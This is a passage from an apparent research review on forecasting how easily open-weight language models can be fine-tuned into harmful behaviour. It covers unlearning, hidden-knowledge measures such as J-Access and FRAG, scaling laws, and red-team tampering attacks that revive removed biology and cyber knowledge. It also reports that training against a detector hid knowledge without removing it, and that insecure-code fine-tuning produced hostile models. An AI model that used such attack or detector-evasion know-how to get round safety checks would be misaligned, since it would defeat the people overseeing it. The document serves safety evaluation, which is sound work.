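Chen, Wei and colleagues use random noise with σ = 0.003 for Qwen2.5-7B, which changes its 7 billion weights by a total distance of about 250. But the guarantee no longer rules out a complete loss of safety once a deliberate change reaches a distance of 0.0075, which is more than 30,000 times shorter. The guarantee also covers only the model with noise added, and an attacker has no reason to add any.

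The basin is wider in some directions than in others. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, took the difference between the weights of a safety-trained Llama-2-7B and its base model, and called this the alignment direction. The model stayed safe over long distances along that direction but quickly lost its safety along the direction of harmful fine-tuning, which was almost perpendicular to it. VISAGE misses this difference because it averages over random directions that mostly resemble neither. An evaluator could measure safety along the harmful direction instead, but finding that direction takes at least a short attack.

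### Knowledge that a model holds but does not express

In an unlearned model, a predictor can test specifically for facts that the model no longer states but still represents internally, since a little fine-tuning may be enough to bring them back. J-Access, from *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), estimates how much of this hidden knowledge remains.

Song and colleagues used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about fictional authors. Researchers first teach a model about all the authors, then use an unlearning method to make it forget some of them, in this case a tenth. They also train a reference model that never sees the forgotten authors, to show what perfect forgetting would look like.

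A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every position in the text, and the model converts only the last layer's lists into scores for possible next words. J-Access reads the lists from earlier layers in five steps.

1. The evaluator asks a question that points to a forgotten author without containing the answer. If the model gives the answer anyway, the evaluator sets the question aside, because ordinary tests already catch such cases. The remaining questions are the silent ones.
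2. The evaluator takes the list h from a layer in the middle or later part of the model and multiplies it by a matrix J. This matrix describes how, on average over ordinary text, a small change at that layer alters the numbers near the end of the model. It translates the earlier list into the form that the model's output stage expects.
3. The output stage converts the result into a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary: z = W · Norm(J · h), where Norm is the model's usual rescaling and W is its output matrix.
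4. If a fragment of the forgotten author's name is among the ten highest scores at any of the chosen layers and positions, the fact counts as accessible.
5. The access rate A is the share of silent questions with an accessible fact.

The raw rate is hard to interpret, because even a model that never saw the author will sometimes have part of the name in its top ten. Song and colleagues therefore place the unlearned model M on a scale between the reference G and the original model O, using the same silent questions for all three:

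J-Access = [A(M) − A(G)] / [A(O) − A(G)].

In an invented example with 200 silent questions, the fact is accessible for 110 in the unlearned model, 150 in the original and 20 in the reference. The score is (0.55 − 0.10) / (0.75 − 0.10), or about 0.69. A score of 0 would mean the facts were only as accessible as in the reference model, which never learned about the authors. A score of 1 would mean unlearning had hidden the facts without making them any less accessible.

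Song and colleagues audited 398 published models, which other researchers had produced with eight unlearning methods at many settings. The median score was 0.69, and 85 per cent of the models had a higher access rate than the reference. Results differed widely by method. The median was 0.00 for NPO, which trains the model to treat the forgotten answers as undesirable, and 1.00 for IdkNLL, which trains it to reply with phrases such as "I don't know" but apparently leaves the knowledge in the model.

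### How well J-Access forecasts recovery

To get labels, Song and colleagues attacked a subset of the 398 models, chosen to cover every method and a range of forgetting scores. They fine-tuned each model on questions about some of the forgotten authors and tested it on the others, so the attack could not teach the test answers. They counted a fact as revived if the answer's overlap with the correct text rose from below half of the original model's level to at least half. They attacked the reference model the same way and subtracted its revival rate, which left the excess that came from hidden knowledge. They also recorded how many steps it took for the average probability of the correct answers to reach half of the original level.

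The table gives Spearman rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1 and show how closely two rankings agree.

| J-Access compared with | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Excess revival | All attacked models | +0.35 |
| Excess revival, adjusted for forgetting and utility scores | All attacked models | +0.33 |
| Excess revival | Within each unlearning method, then combined | +0.45 |
| Excess revival, with words from the answers added to the names | Within each unlearning method, then combined | +0.71 |
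| Excess revival | Only models that passed the usual forgetting test | +0.18 |
| Steps to recover | All attacked models | −0.70 |

Models with more accessible knowledge recovered more of it and needed fewer steps. This pattern held within all eight methods, so J-Access predicts differences between models that share a method as well as identifying the weaker methods.

A correlation of +0.35 is still modest, accounting for only about an eighth of the variation in the models' ranks. J-Access was much better at forecasting the number of steps, but the final score matters more for a release decision. The +0.71 comes from a version of the measure that Song and colleagues had not chosen for their main analysis. The lowest figure, +0.18, comes from the models that passed the ordinary test of forgetting. These models matter most in practice, because a developer is unlikely to release one that failed.

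J-Access did not predict which facts would return. Song and colleagues scored each predictor by the probability that it ranked a fact that returned above one that did not, so guessing would score 0.5. The version of J-Access they had fixed in advance scored 0.504. The version with answer words scored 0.555, slightly below the 0.582 from using the probability the model assigned to the correct answer before the attack. Adding J-Access to the other predictors improved the result by 0.0002.

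They suggest that unlearning mostly blocks a route that many facts share. Training on a few authors would then reopen the route for the others, and which facts came back would depend on the details of the attack. If that is right, J-Access measures how thoroughly the route is blocked. It may help a developer compare two unlearned models, but it can't establish that a particular dangerous procedure is gone.

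Cost is another obstacle to using J-Access outside the laboratory, because J-Access needs a reference model that never learned the material. Producing that model takes one more short fine-tuning run for a benchmark of invented authors, but for hazardous biology a developer might have to train a second large model from scratch on filtered data.

### Training a model to lower its score

Developers who can measure hidden knowledge will be tempted to train models to lower that measurement. Song and colleagues tried this by adding a penalty for accessible knowledge to an unlearning procedure. They used three penalty strengths, including zero, and trained three models with different random seeds at each strength.

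To check whether the knowledge was gone, they used a separate measure, the Unlearning Depth Score, from *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026). It replaces the original model's activations at one layer with those of another model. If the other model lacks a fact, the original becomes less likely to state it. The evaluator first does this with the reference model, measures the drop in log-probability at each layer, Δ₁, and keeps the layers where Δ₁ exceeds 0.05. The evaluator then repeats it with the unlearned model to get Δ₂. The score is the average of Δ₂/Δ₁, limited to the range from 0 to 1, with more weight on layers where Δ₁ is large. A score of 1 means the fact is as absent as in the reference model, and 0 means it is intact. In tests by Lee and colleagues, the score separated 30 models trained on the material from 30 trained without it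 better than 19 other measures did.

The first three rows below show the penalty experiment, and the other rows show models that were not trained against J-Access. GradDiff raises the loss on the material to be forgotten while preserving other knowledge, RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of that material, and IdkDPO trains the model to prefer refusals such as "I don't know".

| Model | Facts revived after attack (%) | J-Access | Unlearning depth | General ability |
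|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 28.3 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Penalty of 5 | 34.7 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Penalty of 10 | 38.7 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| IdkDPO | 2.0 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| GradDiff, deep unlearning | 2.5 | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| GradDiff, shallow unlearning | 80.0 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| RMU, deep unlearning | 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.99 | not given |
| RMU, shallow unlearning | 69.5 | 0.59 | 0.17 | not given |

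The penalty lowered J-Access from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that revived rose from 28 to 39 per cent. Unlearning depth barely changed. The penalty had made the knowledge harder for J-Access to detect without removing it, and the models had also lost some general ability.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the score is s = K × R, where K is the knowledge that remains and R is how easily the evaluator's tool can read it. If R is about the same in every model, a lower s means less knowledge. But a developer who trains a model to lower s can reduce either factor, and training will reduce whichever is easier to change. Suppose K starts at 0.8 and R at 0.9, for a score of 0.72. Deleting nearly half of the knowledge (K = 0.45) lowers the score to about 0.40, and so does making the knowledge harder to read (R = 0.5). An evaluator who had learned from ordinary models that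 0.40 was fairly safe would be wrong about a model whose knowledge had only become harder to read.

This explains why the score could fall while the knowledge stayed, but not why recovery got worse. The penalty may have interfered with the rest of the unlearning procedure. The experiment is also small, with one way of applying the penalty and a fall in J-Access of only 0.12. It shows that a developer can lower the score without making the model safer, but not how often this would happen.

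Selecting among models can have a milder version of the same effect. A developer who trains 40 versions and releases the one with the lowest predicted risk will tend to pick a version whose risk the predictor has underestimated. It is safest to keep the predictor out of both training and selection. If developers use it for either, they need to run new attacks on the resulting models, because the predictor's accuracy on other models no longer applies. An independent check such as unlearning depth helps, but only if nobody has trained against it too.

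### Which weights an unlearning method changes

Another group of predictors compares the weights before and after unlearning. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied image classifiers that had forgotten particular training examples. Fine-tuning on the remaining examples alone could raise accuracy on the forgotten ones from about 50 per cent to nearly 100. Models whose weights had moved farther from the original were harder to restore, which suggested plain distance as a predictor:

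distance = √(sum of all squared changes in the weights).

But random damage also moves the weights a long way. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, therefore proposed the forget-retain alignment gap, or FRAG, which depends on where the changes fall. The evaluator runs the original model on 128 passages of the material to be forgotten and 128 of the material to be kept. Each weight multiplies one input, so the evaluator records how strongly that input is active on each kind of text. For a weight w whose input has activity f on the forget material and r on the retain material,

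forget importance F = |w| × f / r,
retain importance R = |w| × r / f.

(The actual formulas add a tiny constant to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) If D is the squared change that unlearning made to each weight, then

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D),

where the cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers follow the same pattern. FRAG is high when unlearning has mostly changed weights that matter for the forgotten material and spared those that matter for everything else.

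For example, suppose a model has two weights of size 1. The first has activity 4 on forget text and 1 on retain text, and the second has the reverse. One unlearning method changes only the first weight, by 1. Another changes both weights by 3. The second method scores higher on distance, 4.2 to 1, but the first scores higher on FRAG, 0.94 to 0.

One reason to expect FRAG to forecast relearning is that fine-tuning changes a weight in proportion to the activity of its input. If the input is inactive on the attacker's data, training can't move the weight back. This argument is strongest when the attacker has only retain material. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues note that it weakens when the attacker also has the forgotten texts, which activate those inputs again.

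They tested FRAG on TOFU with Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. Each attack lasted one epoch and used the retain material, the forget material or both. The outcome was the rise in extraction strength, which is high if the model can complete a forgotten answer after seeing only a small part of it. They report these rank correlations for the attack with both kinds of data over 30 unlearned models, leaving out any whose general ability had collapsed. A good predictor should have a strongly negative correlation.

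| Models | Distance | FRAG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −0.56 | −0.92 |
| 3 billion parameters | −0.17 | −0.72 |
| All 30 | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| All except those made with FRP | −0.10 | −0.74 |

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues designed FRP on the same principle as FRAG. It zeroes the weights that matter most for the forgotten material and least for the rest. Leaving out the FRP models was a sensible check, because FRAG's correlation could otherwise have come from detecting them.

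However, the published scores and outcomes for each of the 15 smaller models support a weaker result. They reproduce the −0.56 for distance but give about −0.66 for FRAG instead of −0.92. Rounding can't explain the gap, because even the most favourable way of breaking ties gives only −0.70. Without the FRP models, the result for FRAG is about −0.33, no better than the −0.36 for distance. FRAG's advantage on the 1-billion-parameter model is therefore in doubt until someone explains why the published data don't reproduce the −0.92.

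In the same figures, FRAG gives much higher scores to the two pruning methods, which change a small share of the weights, than to methods that change nearly all of them slightly. The pruned models also recovered less. But among the nine smaller models with changes spread across the weights, those with higher FRAG scores tended to recover slightly more, although a higher score should indicate less recovery. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG ranks such models only coarsely, and most unlearning methods produce models like these.

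They also tested FRAG on hazardous knowledge, using the cybersecurity questions in WMDP. The attack lasted one epoch and used only retain material. Before any unlearning, the Qwen model answered 58.3 per cent of the questions correctly and the Zephyr model 44.6 per cent. SP is an earlier pruning method, and "noise" means random changes not meant to remove anything.

| Model | Method | Distance | FRAG × 100 | Accuracy, before → after attack | MMLU before attack |
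|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | RMU | 26 | 0.19 | 47.9 → 55.2 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | SP | 464 | 3.15 | 51.5 → 51.3 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | FRP | 443 | 9.20 | 42.9 → 41.7 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Noise | 404 | 0.39 | 56.2 → 53.5 | 74.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 5 | 0.11 | 27.0 → 42.4 | 57.4 |
| Zephyr-7B | SP | 52 | 2.15 | 41.4 → 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Zephyr-7B | FRP | 50 | 6.31 | 34.4 → 37.6 | 53.3 |

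The distance measure places the noisy model close to FRP, although the noise had removed almost no cybersecurity knowledge. FRAG gives the noisy model a low score. FRAG's ranking of the three unlearning methods also matches their ranking by accuracy after the attack on both models. On Zephyr, it does not match the ranking by accuracy regained, because FRP regained 3.2 points and SP regained none, so whether FRAG succeeds on Zephyr depends on which outcome the evaluators chose.

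A retain-only attack is a weak source of labels. On TOFU, the 3-billion-parameter model with a tenth of the authors removed by RMU had an extraction strength of 0.03 before any attack. Fine-tuning on retain material raised it to 0.06, but adding the forgotten texts raised it to 0.81. Longer training also changed extraction strength, as shown by the following results from a separate set of runs on the smaller model, using both kinds of data.

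| Unlearning method | Before attack | 1 epoch | 3 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| NPO | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| FRP | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Reference that never saw the authors | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.37 |

The order of the methods stays the same, so a predictor might still rank them correctly. But FRP and NPO look almost as safe as a model never trained on the authors after one epoch, though not after ten. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports a similar result for hazardous biology, where none of the unlearning methods tested could prevent relearning once enough learning rates were tried.

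FRP is close to optimising for a high FRAG score and, unlike the penalty experiment on J-Access, it made models more resistant. When Chen, Hsieh and colleagues compared models with similar general ability, FRP models recovered 1.9 to 4.9 times less than RMU models. Acting on a predictor can therefore help if the predictor measures something that causes the resistance. However, FRP cut the Qwen model's MMLU score by about 15 per cent, more than the 10 per cent loss that evaluators often allow an attack to cause.

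On one processor, FRAG takes 25 seconds for the smaller Llama model and about four minutes for Qwen2.5-14B, compared with half an hour to more than an hour for the shortest attack. It also needs no reference model. But it requires both versions of the weights and a sample of the dangerous material, so an outside evaluator who has only the released model can't compute it.

### Predicting ordinary fine-tuning

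VISAGE, J-Access and FRAG all concern behaviour or knowledge that a model already has. For an attacker who wants to add a skill, the closest evidence comes from harmless fine-tuning. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, made 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model by changing its training objective and the mix and filtering of its data. They fine-tuned every variant on common-sense reasoning, answering questions from retrieved documents, and answering questions from memory. For each of the 1,225 pairs of variants, they tested whether a measurement taken before fine-tuning could predict which would do better afterwards.

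The obvious candidate was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. Another was the model's score on a task with a few worked examples in the prompt. Zeng and colleagues also trained a classifier to combine five such measurements. They repeatedly trained it on pairs from 30 variants and tested it on pairs from the other 20. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in the right order.

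| Predictor | Common-sense reasoning | Retrieved documents | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 31 | 37 | 33 |
| Score with worked examples (document task) | 69 | 72 | 68 |
| Combined classifier | 75 | 73 | 75 |

Perplexity was worse than guessing on all three tasks. Picking the model with the higher perplexity would have been right for 63 to 69 per cent of pairs, and the classifier seems to have used this pattern. But among models of different sizes, lower perplexity usually goes with better results after fine-tuning. A predictor's relationship to fine-tuning results can therefore reverse from one collection of models to another, so evaluators should validate it on models that differ from each other in the same ways as those they will use it on.

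The combined classifier was still wrong about a quarter of the time, mostly on pairs with a small true difference. Zeng and colleagues found that accuracy was near 50 per cent in the fifth of pairs with the smallest differences and about 90 per cent in the fifth with the largest. The classifier was more useful for making a shortlist, since its top seven or eight variants always included the best one. A developer could use a similar shortlist to choose which versions to attack in full, though this would save only part of the work.

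The classifier also needed results from 30 fine-tuned models before it could predict anything. That is practical for ordinary tasks, but for harmful fine-tuning it would mean running 30 best-effort attacks. The evidence is also smaller than it looks, since the 1,225 pairs all come from the same 50 models.

### Harmless stand-ins and dangerous knowledge

Very little of this evidence involves dangerous capability.

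| Predictor | What the labels measured | Dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|
| VISAGE | Whether answers to harmful requests contained a refusal phrase | Harmful compliance only, since nobody graded the quality of the help |
| J-Access | Recovery of facts about invented authors | No |
| FRAG | Recovery of facts about invented authors, and of cybersecurity knowledge | Only for the cybersecurity questions, on two base models |
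| Pre-training indicators | Reasoning and question answering | No |

Harmless stand-ins let researchers publish everything, attack hundreds of models and know exactly what each model was taught. J-Access could not have had a perfect reference model without them. But facts about invented authors are short, unrelated to anything else and recently added by fine-tuning, whereas hazardous biology overlaps with ordinary biology and a model learns it gradually from many texts. Hazardous biology may therefore be harder to remove without damaging the model, and an attacker may be able to rebuild some of it from what remains.

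Researchers could test both predictors more directly with existing models. The filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues could serve as the reference that J-Access needs. Hossain and colleagues have worst-case scores for 21 open-weight models, and computing VISAGE for those would require generating only a few thousand short answers per model. This would test VISAGE on 21 models instead of two, against labels from a much stronger search for attacks.

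## Short training runs and weaker attacks as predictors

A short fine-tuning run shows how a model responds to training, which measurements on the unmodified model don't. The evaluator trains the model on a few hundred examples or for a few dozen steps, measures the result at several points, and extrapolates to the size of attack that matters for the release. A trial on one per cent of the data, with the same number of epochs, takes about one per cent of the compute of the full run.

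If a short run, say on 50 examples, pushes a model over the danger threshold, the model is also dangerous at every larger budget, because an attacker with more budget can still run the smaller attack. A low score after a short run is harder to interpret, because the score may be near its maximum or about to rise.

### Slow starts

In *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied a harmless version of this problem. They tried to predict which of many models would do best after fine-tuning on a large dataset, using only small samples of it. They fine-tuned 30 models with 100 million to 7 billion parameters on translation, summarisation and instruction following, using between 200 and 1.6 million examples. They measured the loss on held-out examples, which falls as a model improves at the task.

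In training from scratch, the loss usually falls along a straight line if both the loss and the amount of data are on logarithmic scales. Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuning follows such a line only once there is enough data. With less, the curve starts out nearly flat and gradually steepens. They call the two parts the pre-power phase and the power phase, and fit both with one formula, the rectified scaling law:

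L(D) = B / (Dₗ + D^β) + E.

L(D) is the loss after fine-tuning on D examples, E is the loss with unlimited data, β reflects how quickly more data lowers the loss, and B adjusts the initial loss. Dₗ is what the model had already learned about the task before fine-tuning. While D^β is small compared with Dₗ, more data barely changes the denominator, so the loss hardly moves. The older law has no Dₗ term, so its slope can only get flatter. Its average error on the same results was about five times that of the newer law (0.036 against 0.007).

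In an invented example, the training data is hazardous, so a lower loss means a more dangerous model. Model X has Dₗ = 100, B = 300 and E = 1. Model Z has Dₗ = 10, B = 15 and E = 2. Both have β = 0.5.

| Examples | 100 | 400 | 1,600 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 160,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of model X | 3.73 | 3.50 | 3.14 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| Loss of model Z | 2.75 | 2.50 | 2.30 | 2.14 | 2.07 | 2.04 |

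An evaluator who stops at 400 examples and draws a straight line through the first two points on logarithmic scales will predict final losses of 2.67 for X and 1.66 for Z. The true values are 1.60 and 2.04, so the forecast puts the models in the wrong order. Lin and colleagues derived the point at which the curve is steepest:

D = (Dₗ² + B · Dₗ / E)^(1/(2β)).

This is about 175 examples for Z but 40,000 for X. A third measurement would have given some warning, because X's curve is about 1.7 times as steep between 400 and 1,600 examples as between 100 and 400. With real models, variation between seeds could hide a change in slope of that size.

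The same thing happened with real models. LaMini-GPT-124M did best after training on a full dataset but poorly after training on small samples. Choosing a model by either its small-sample results or its scores before training would have led to Cerebras-GPT-256M instead.

To reduce such errors, Lin and colleagues train on the largest sample their budget allows, then on repeatedly halved samples, and fit a straight line to the results. They stop when a new point falls far from the line, which suggests it belongs to the pre-power phase. With an eighth of the data, the correlation between predicted and actual results was between 0.91 and 0.99. With 1/512 of the data, it averaged 0.66, compared with 0.39 for ranking models by their small-sample results. The method's correlation at that size was lowest, at 0.46, for following instructions, the task on which models took longest to reach the power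 phase.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the method predicts less well when every measurement falls in the pre-power phase. This could easily happen with a defended model, because many defences are meant to slow the early part of an attack.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LENSLLM*, kept the shape of the formula but replaced the constant Dₗ with a quantity calculated from the model:

L(D) = B / (F(Θ,t) + D^β) + E.

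Θ is the neural tangent kernel, which describes how strongly a training step on one example would change the model's output on another. F(Θ,t) is the squared error that would remain after t steps if Θ stayed constant. On 14 models, the errors in predicted loss were between 0.017 and 0.036, compared with 0.087 to 0.150 for the rectified law. The rankings' correlation with actual results improved much less, from 0.75–0.84 to 0.78–0.86. The method used 77 to 88 per cent less computation than fine-tuning every model in full.

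Zeng, Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation of the two phases, based on an upper bound on the loss. The bound contains two terms that fall as different powers of the amount of data. But on logarithmic scales, the sum of two such terms can only flatten as the data grows, so these terms don't explain why the curve steepens. The evidence for a slow start therefore comes from the experiments, which used harmless data and mostly small, older models.

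### Predicting one specified run

A predictor can also learn from completed runs how early measurements relate to the final result. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) trains one to predict the MMLU score from 14 features of the dataset and ten measurements from a 100-step trial run, or probe. The features include the dataset's size, its share of near-duplicates and how well the model predicts its text. The probe measurements include how quickly and steadily the loss falls.

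Luo and colleagues carried out more than 1,300 LoRA runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and kept 370 for testing. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight.

| Predictor | Error (percentage points) | Predictions within 3 points (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation from the probe | 7.43 | 32.8 |
| Dataset features only | 3.50 | 49.3 |
| Probe features only | 3.38 | 55.6 |
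| Results from smaller models (ProxyLM) | 2.11 | 85.8 |
| TuneAhead | 1.47 | 95.1 |

The probe took about eight minutes, compared with about three GPU-hours for a full run. Extending it to 200 steps made almost no difference.

The runs were fairly easy to tell apart because many went badly. The published errors imply that the final scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points. One run ended at 20.2 per cent, which is worse than guessing, and TuneAhead correctly predicted a low score. Luo and colleagues then raised the score to 48.7 per cent by lowering the learning rate, adjusting the optimiser and removing duplicates and outliers from the data. The original prediction would therefore have been a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could achieve.

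TuneAhead predicts the result of an ordinary run with a given dataset and settings. In most of the experiments, this result is an average over three seeds. A risk assessor instead needs Y*(M,b), the best result of any hostile run within the budget. Averaging over seeds also removes the variation between runs that an attacker exploits by keeping the best of many.

An evaluator could still use such a predictor to speed up the search for strong attacks. They could probe 40 candidate attacks in about five hours and then complete only the most promising few, whereas running all 40 in full would take about 120 GPU-hours. In a similar screening test, TuneAhead kept 96 per cent of the runs that actually scored above 50 per cent, but only 84 per cent of those that scored above 70 per cent. The second figure is uncertain because it is based on only about eleven runs, but an evaluator most needs to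 find these rare, very successful runs.

The larger obstacle is that Luo and colleagues had to train a new predictor for each base model. With 400 runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct the error was 5.02 points, and with 450 on Qwen2-0.5B it was 3.75. On the Llama model, 73 per cent of predictions were within 3 points, so a minority must have missed by much more. An evaluator who wanted such a predictor for attacks on a new model would have to attack that model hundreds of times. The best of those attacks would already be a good measure of the model's harmful fine-tunability, so the predictor would add little. Luo and colleagues suggest that a small calibration set might be enough to adapt a predictor to a new model, but they have not yet shown this.

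### Predicting one kind of attack from another

Evaluators could also run several different kinds of weak attack and use the pattern of results to predict the effect of a stronger one. The most detailed evidence on how different attacks relate comes from experiments by Che and colleagues on unlearned models. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each of eight unlearning methods, saved eight versions during each training run, and added one published model, for a total of 65. They then ran eleven attacks on each model and recorded how much each attack raised its WMDP biology score.

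Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model:

- Two added disturbances to its internal activity.
- One removed the 15 per cent of weights that seemed least important.
- One fine-tuned it on encyclopaedia text.
- Two fine-tuned it on biology papers, one with LoRA and one by changing all the weights.

Principal component analysis reduces a table of results to a few scores per model that reproduce most of the differences in the table. Three of these scores explained 89 per cent of the variation across the eleven attacks. A model's resistance to one attack is therefore related to its resistance to others, and a few attacks might substitute for many.

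Che and colleagues used the results of tampering attacks to predict those of prompt attacks. Fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. As a harder test, the UK AI Security Institute supplied a private attack that the researchers working on the defences could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. The pruning and encyclopaedia attacks were weaker, but their results correlated with those of the prompt attacks, including the private one. The team also predicted the result of the worst prompt attack from the results of four other attacks. The fit rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when those four included tampering attacks, but including them did not consistently improve predictions of the average result across prompt attacks.

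The team repeated the experiment on nine models from other developers, eight of which had been trained to refuse harmful requests. Three components explained 96 per cent of the variation, and fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on eight of the nine. With so few models, the two kinds of attack were not clearly correlated.

None of these experiments tested whether a small fine-tuning attack predicts a large one. The main text gives a limit of 16 steps and 128 examples, and the longest attacks listed in the appendix used only 50 steps and 400 examples.

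The 89 per cent figure is weak evidence that such predictions would work. The results of the prompt attacks were so similar, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.97, that one component could account for much of the variation in five columns of the table. The results of the two biology fine-tuning attacks differed from those of the other nine attacks, and also differed considerably from each other. If two small fine-tuning attacks identify different models as vulnerable, it is risky to use either to predict the results of a large one. The 89 per cent figure also measures how well the components fit the attacks used to find them, which is easier than predicting a new attack. Of the 65 models, 64 are snapshots from eight training procedures applied to the same model, so they are less varied than their number suggests.

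TAR shows how a small attack can mislead. Only one of nine fine-tuning settings raised the TAR model's score by more than 10 percentage points, and its highest score under any tampering attack was 36 per cent. Qi and colleagues raised the score above 60 per cent with attacks of up to 1,000 steps. They used a different version of TAR, so the comparison is rough, but an evaluator who relied on the small attacks would have thought that attackers could not recover most of the knowledge.

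Predictions also carried over poorly to another test of biology knowledge, run by the UK AI Security Institute. Scores on that test had a correlation of 0.64 with WMDP scores. After Che and colleagues controlled for WMDP scores, most tampering results were only weakly related to the remaining variation in the Institute's scores.

Researchers could test the missing step because Che and colleagues have published 64 of the models. This would involve attacking each model for several thousand fine-tuning steps and trying to predict the results from the small attacks, leaving out one unlearning method at a time when fitting the predictor. Testing the predictor on the omitted method would show whether it works for a new defence. Che and colleagues already used this kind of test for prompt attacks.

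### From small models to larger ones

Another way to save compute is to fine-tune a smaller model. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this to forecast abilities that appear suddenly. On some tests, models do no better than chance until their original training reaches a certain point, after which their scores rise. Fine-tuning on the task makes the rise begin in weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moves it earlier still. Snell and colleagues described this with two equations:

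score = A · max(E(D) − L, 0) + B,
E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C.

L is the loss from the model's original training, which is lower for more capable models. E(D) is the loss at which a model fine-tuned on D examples starts to beat the baseline B. The constants come from fine-tuning weak models on different amounts of data. Setting D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt then predicts when larger models will show the ability without fine-tuning.

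Snell and colleagues fitted the equations to unfinished versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The predicted starting point was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four tests. They then removed the stronger versions to test how far ahead the method could predict.

| Test | Successful forecast, in multiples of training compute |
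|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.9 |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 2.3 |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 |

Four times the compute is enough to train a model with about twice as many parameters on twice as much data. A developer could therefore use a 7-billion-parameter model to forecast one with 14 billion, but not one with several hundred billion. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had made predictions across a 1,000-fold difference in compute, though only for abilities that smaller models already showed. Snell and colleagues also forecast that Llama 2 would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, but nobody can check this forecast because no Llama 2 model of that size exists.

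The forecast concerns what a larger model can do when prompted, not after an attack. A finding more relevant to attacks is that models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters with the same original training loss also scored about the same after fine-tuning. If this holds for hazardous skills, a developer could attack small models and estimate the result for a larger one from its training loss. But the models in the study differed only in size and amount of training, and safety training or a defence could easily change how training loss relates to scores after fine-tuning.

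Other teams do not seem to have tested the method directly. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists it as one of several approaches to forecasting. Newer evidence supports using the original training loss as a predictor. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that this loss predicts performance after extensive reinforcement learning more closely than it predicts performance before it.

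### Refusals, hidden knowledge and new skills

Short runs are most informative about refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues showed that refusal ablation can remove them without training. An attack that uses little compute therefore often reveals most of the compliance that one using much more would. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, LoRA attacks reached almost the same average harmfulness as full fine-tuning.

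Defences make the results of short runs less reliable. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that one defence, PATCHER, kept a consistent lead over its rivals as the number of attack steps increased. A short attack would have been enough to pick the best defence in that comparison, but it might not have predicted the final score correctly. Zloczower and colleagues found that all their defended models became more harmful with continued training.

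Side effects can also appear later than the behaviour the attacker is training for. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code sometimes makes it hostile when answering unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master the training task before they become hostile, so an evaluator who stops training once the model has learned the task would miss the hostility. The effect was consistent across seeds in only 2 of 12 open models.

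In tests for hidden knowledge, fast recovery is strong evidence that the knowledge was still there, while slow recovery may mean that it is gone or better protected. In the tests by Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, one epoch was enough to rank three unlearning methods, but only the longer attack showed how much knowledge would come back.

Short runs are least informative when the attacker uses reinforcement learning to build a new skill. In common versions of the method, the model learns only from problems on which its attempts earn different grades. If it makes 16 attempts at each problem and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, only about 1.6 per cent of problems will produce at least one success, and it learns nothing from the rest. At a 5 per cent success rate, 56 per cent of problems produce at least one. Progress can therefore be very slow at first and speed up once the model begins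 to succeed.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted this pattern with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R(C) is the success rate after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the rate at the start, A is the ceiling, and C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain. B sets how steep the curve is. Early in training, when C is much smaller than C_mid, the gain is approximately

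(A − R₀) · (C / C_mid)^B.

Early measurements can't separate the ceiling from the speed of learning, because a high ceiling with slow progress looks the same at first as a low ceiling with fast progress. In an invented example, two models start at zero and have B = 1. One has a ceiling of 0.30 and reaches half of it after 1,000 GPU-hours, while the other has a ceiling of 0.90 and reaches half of it after 3,000 GPU-hours.

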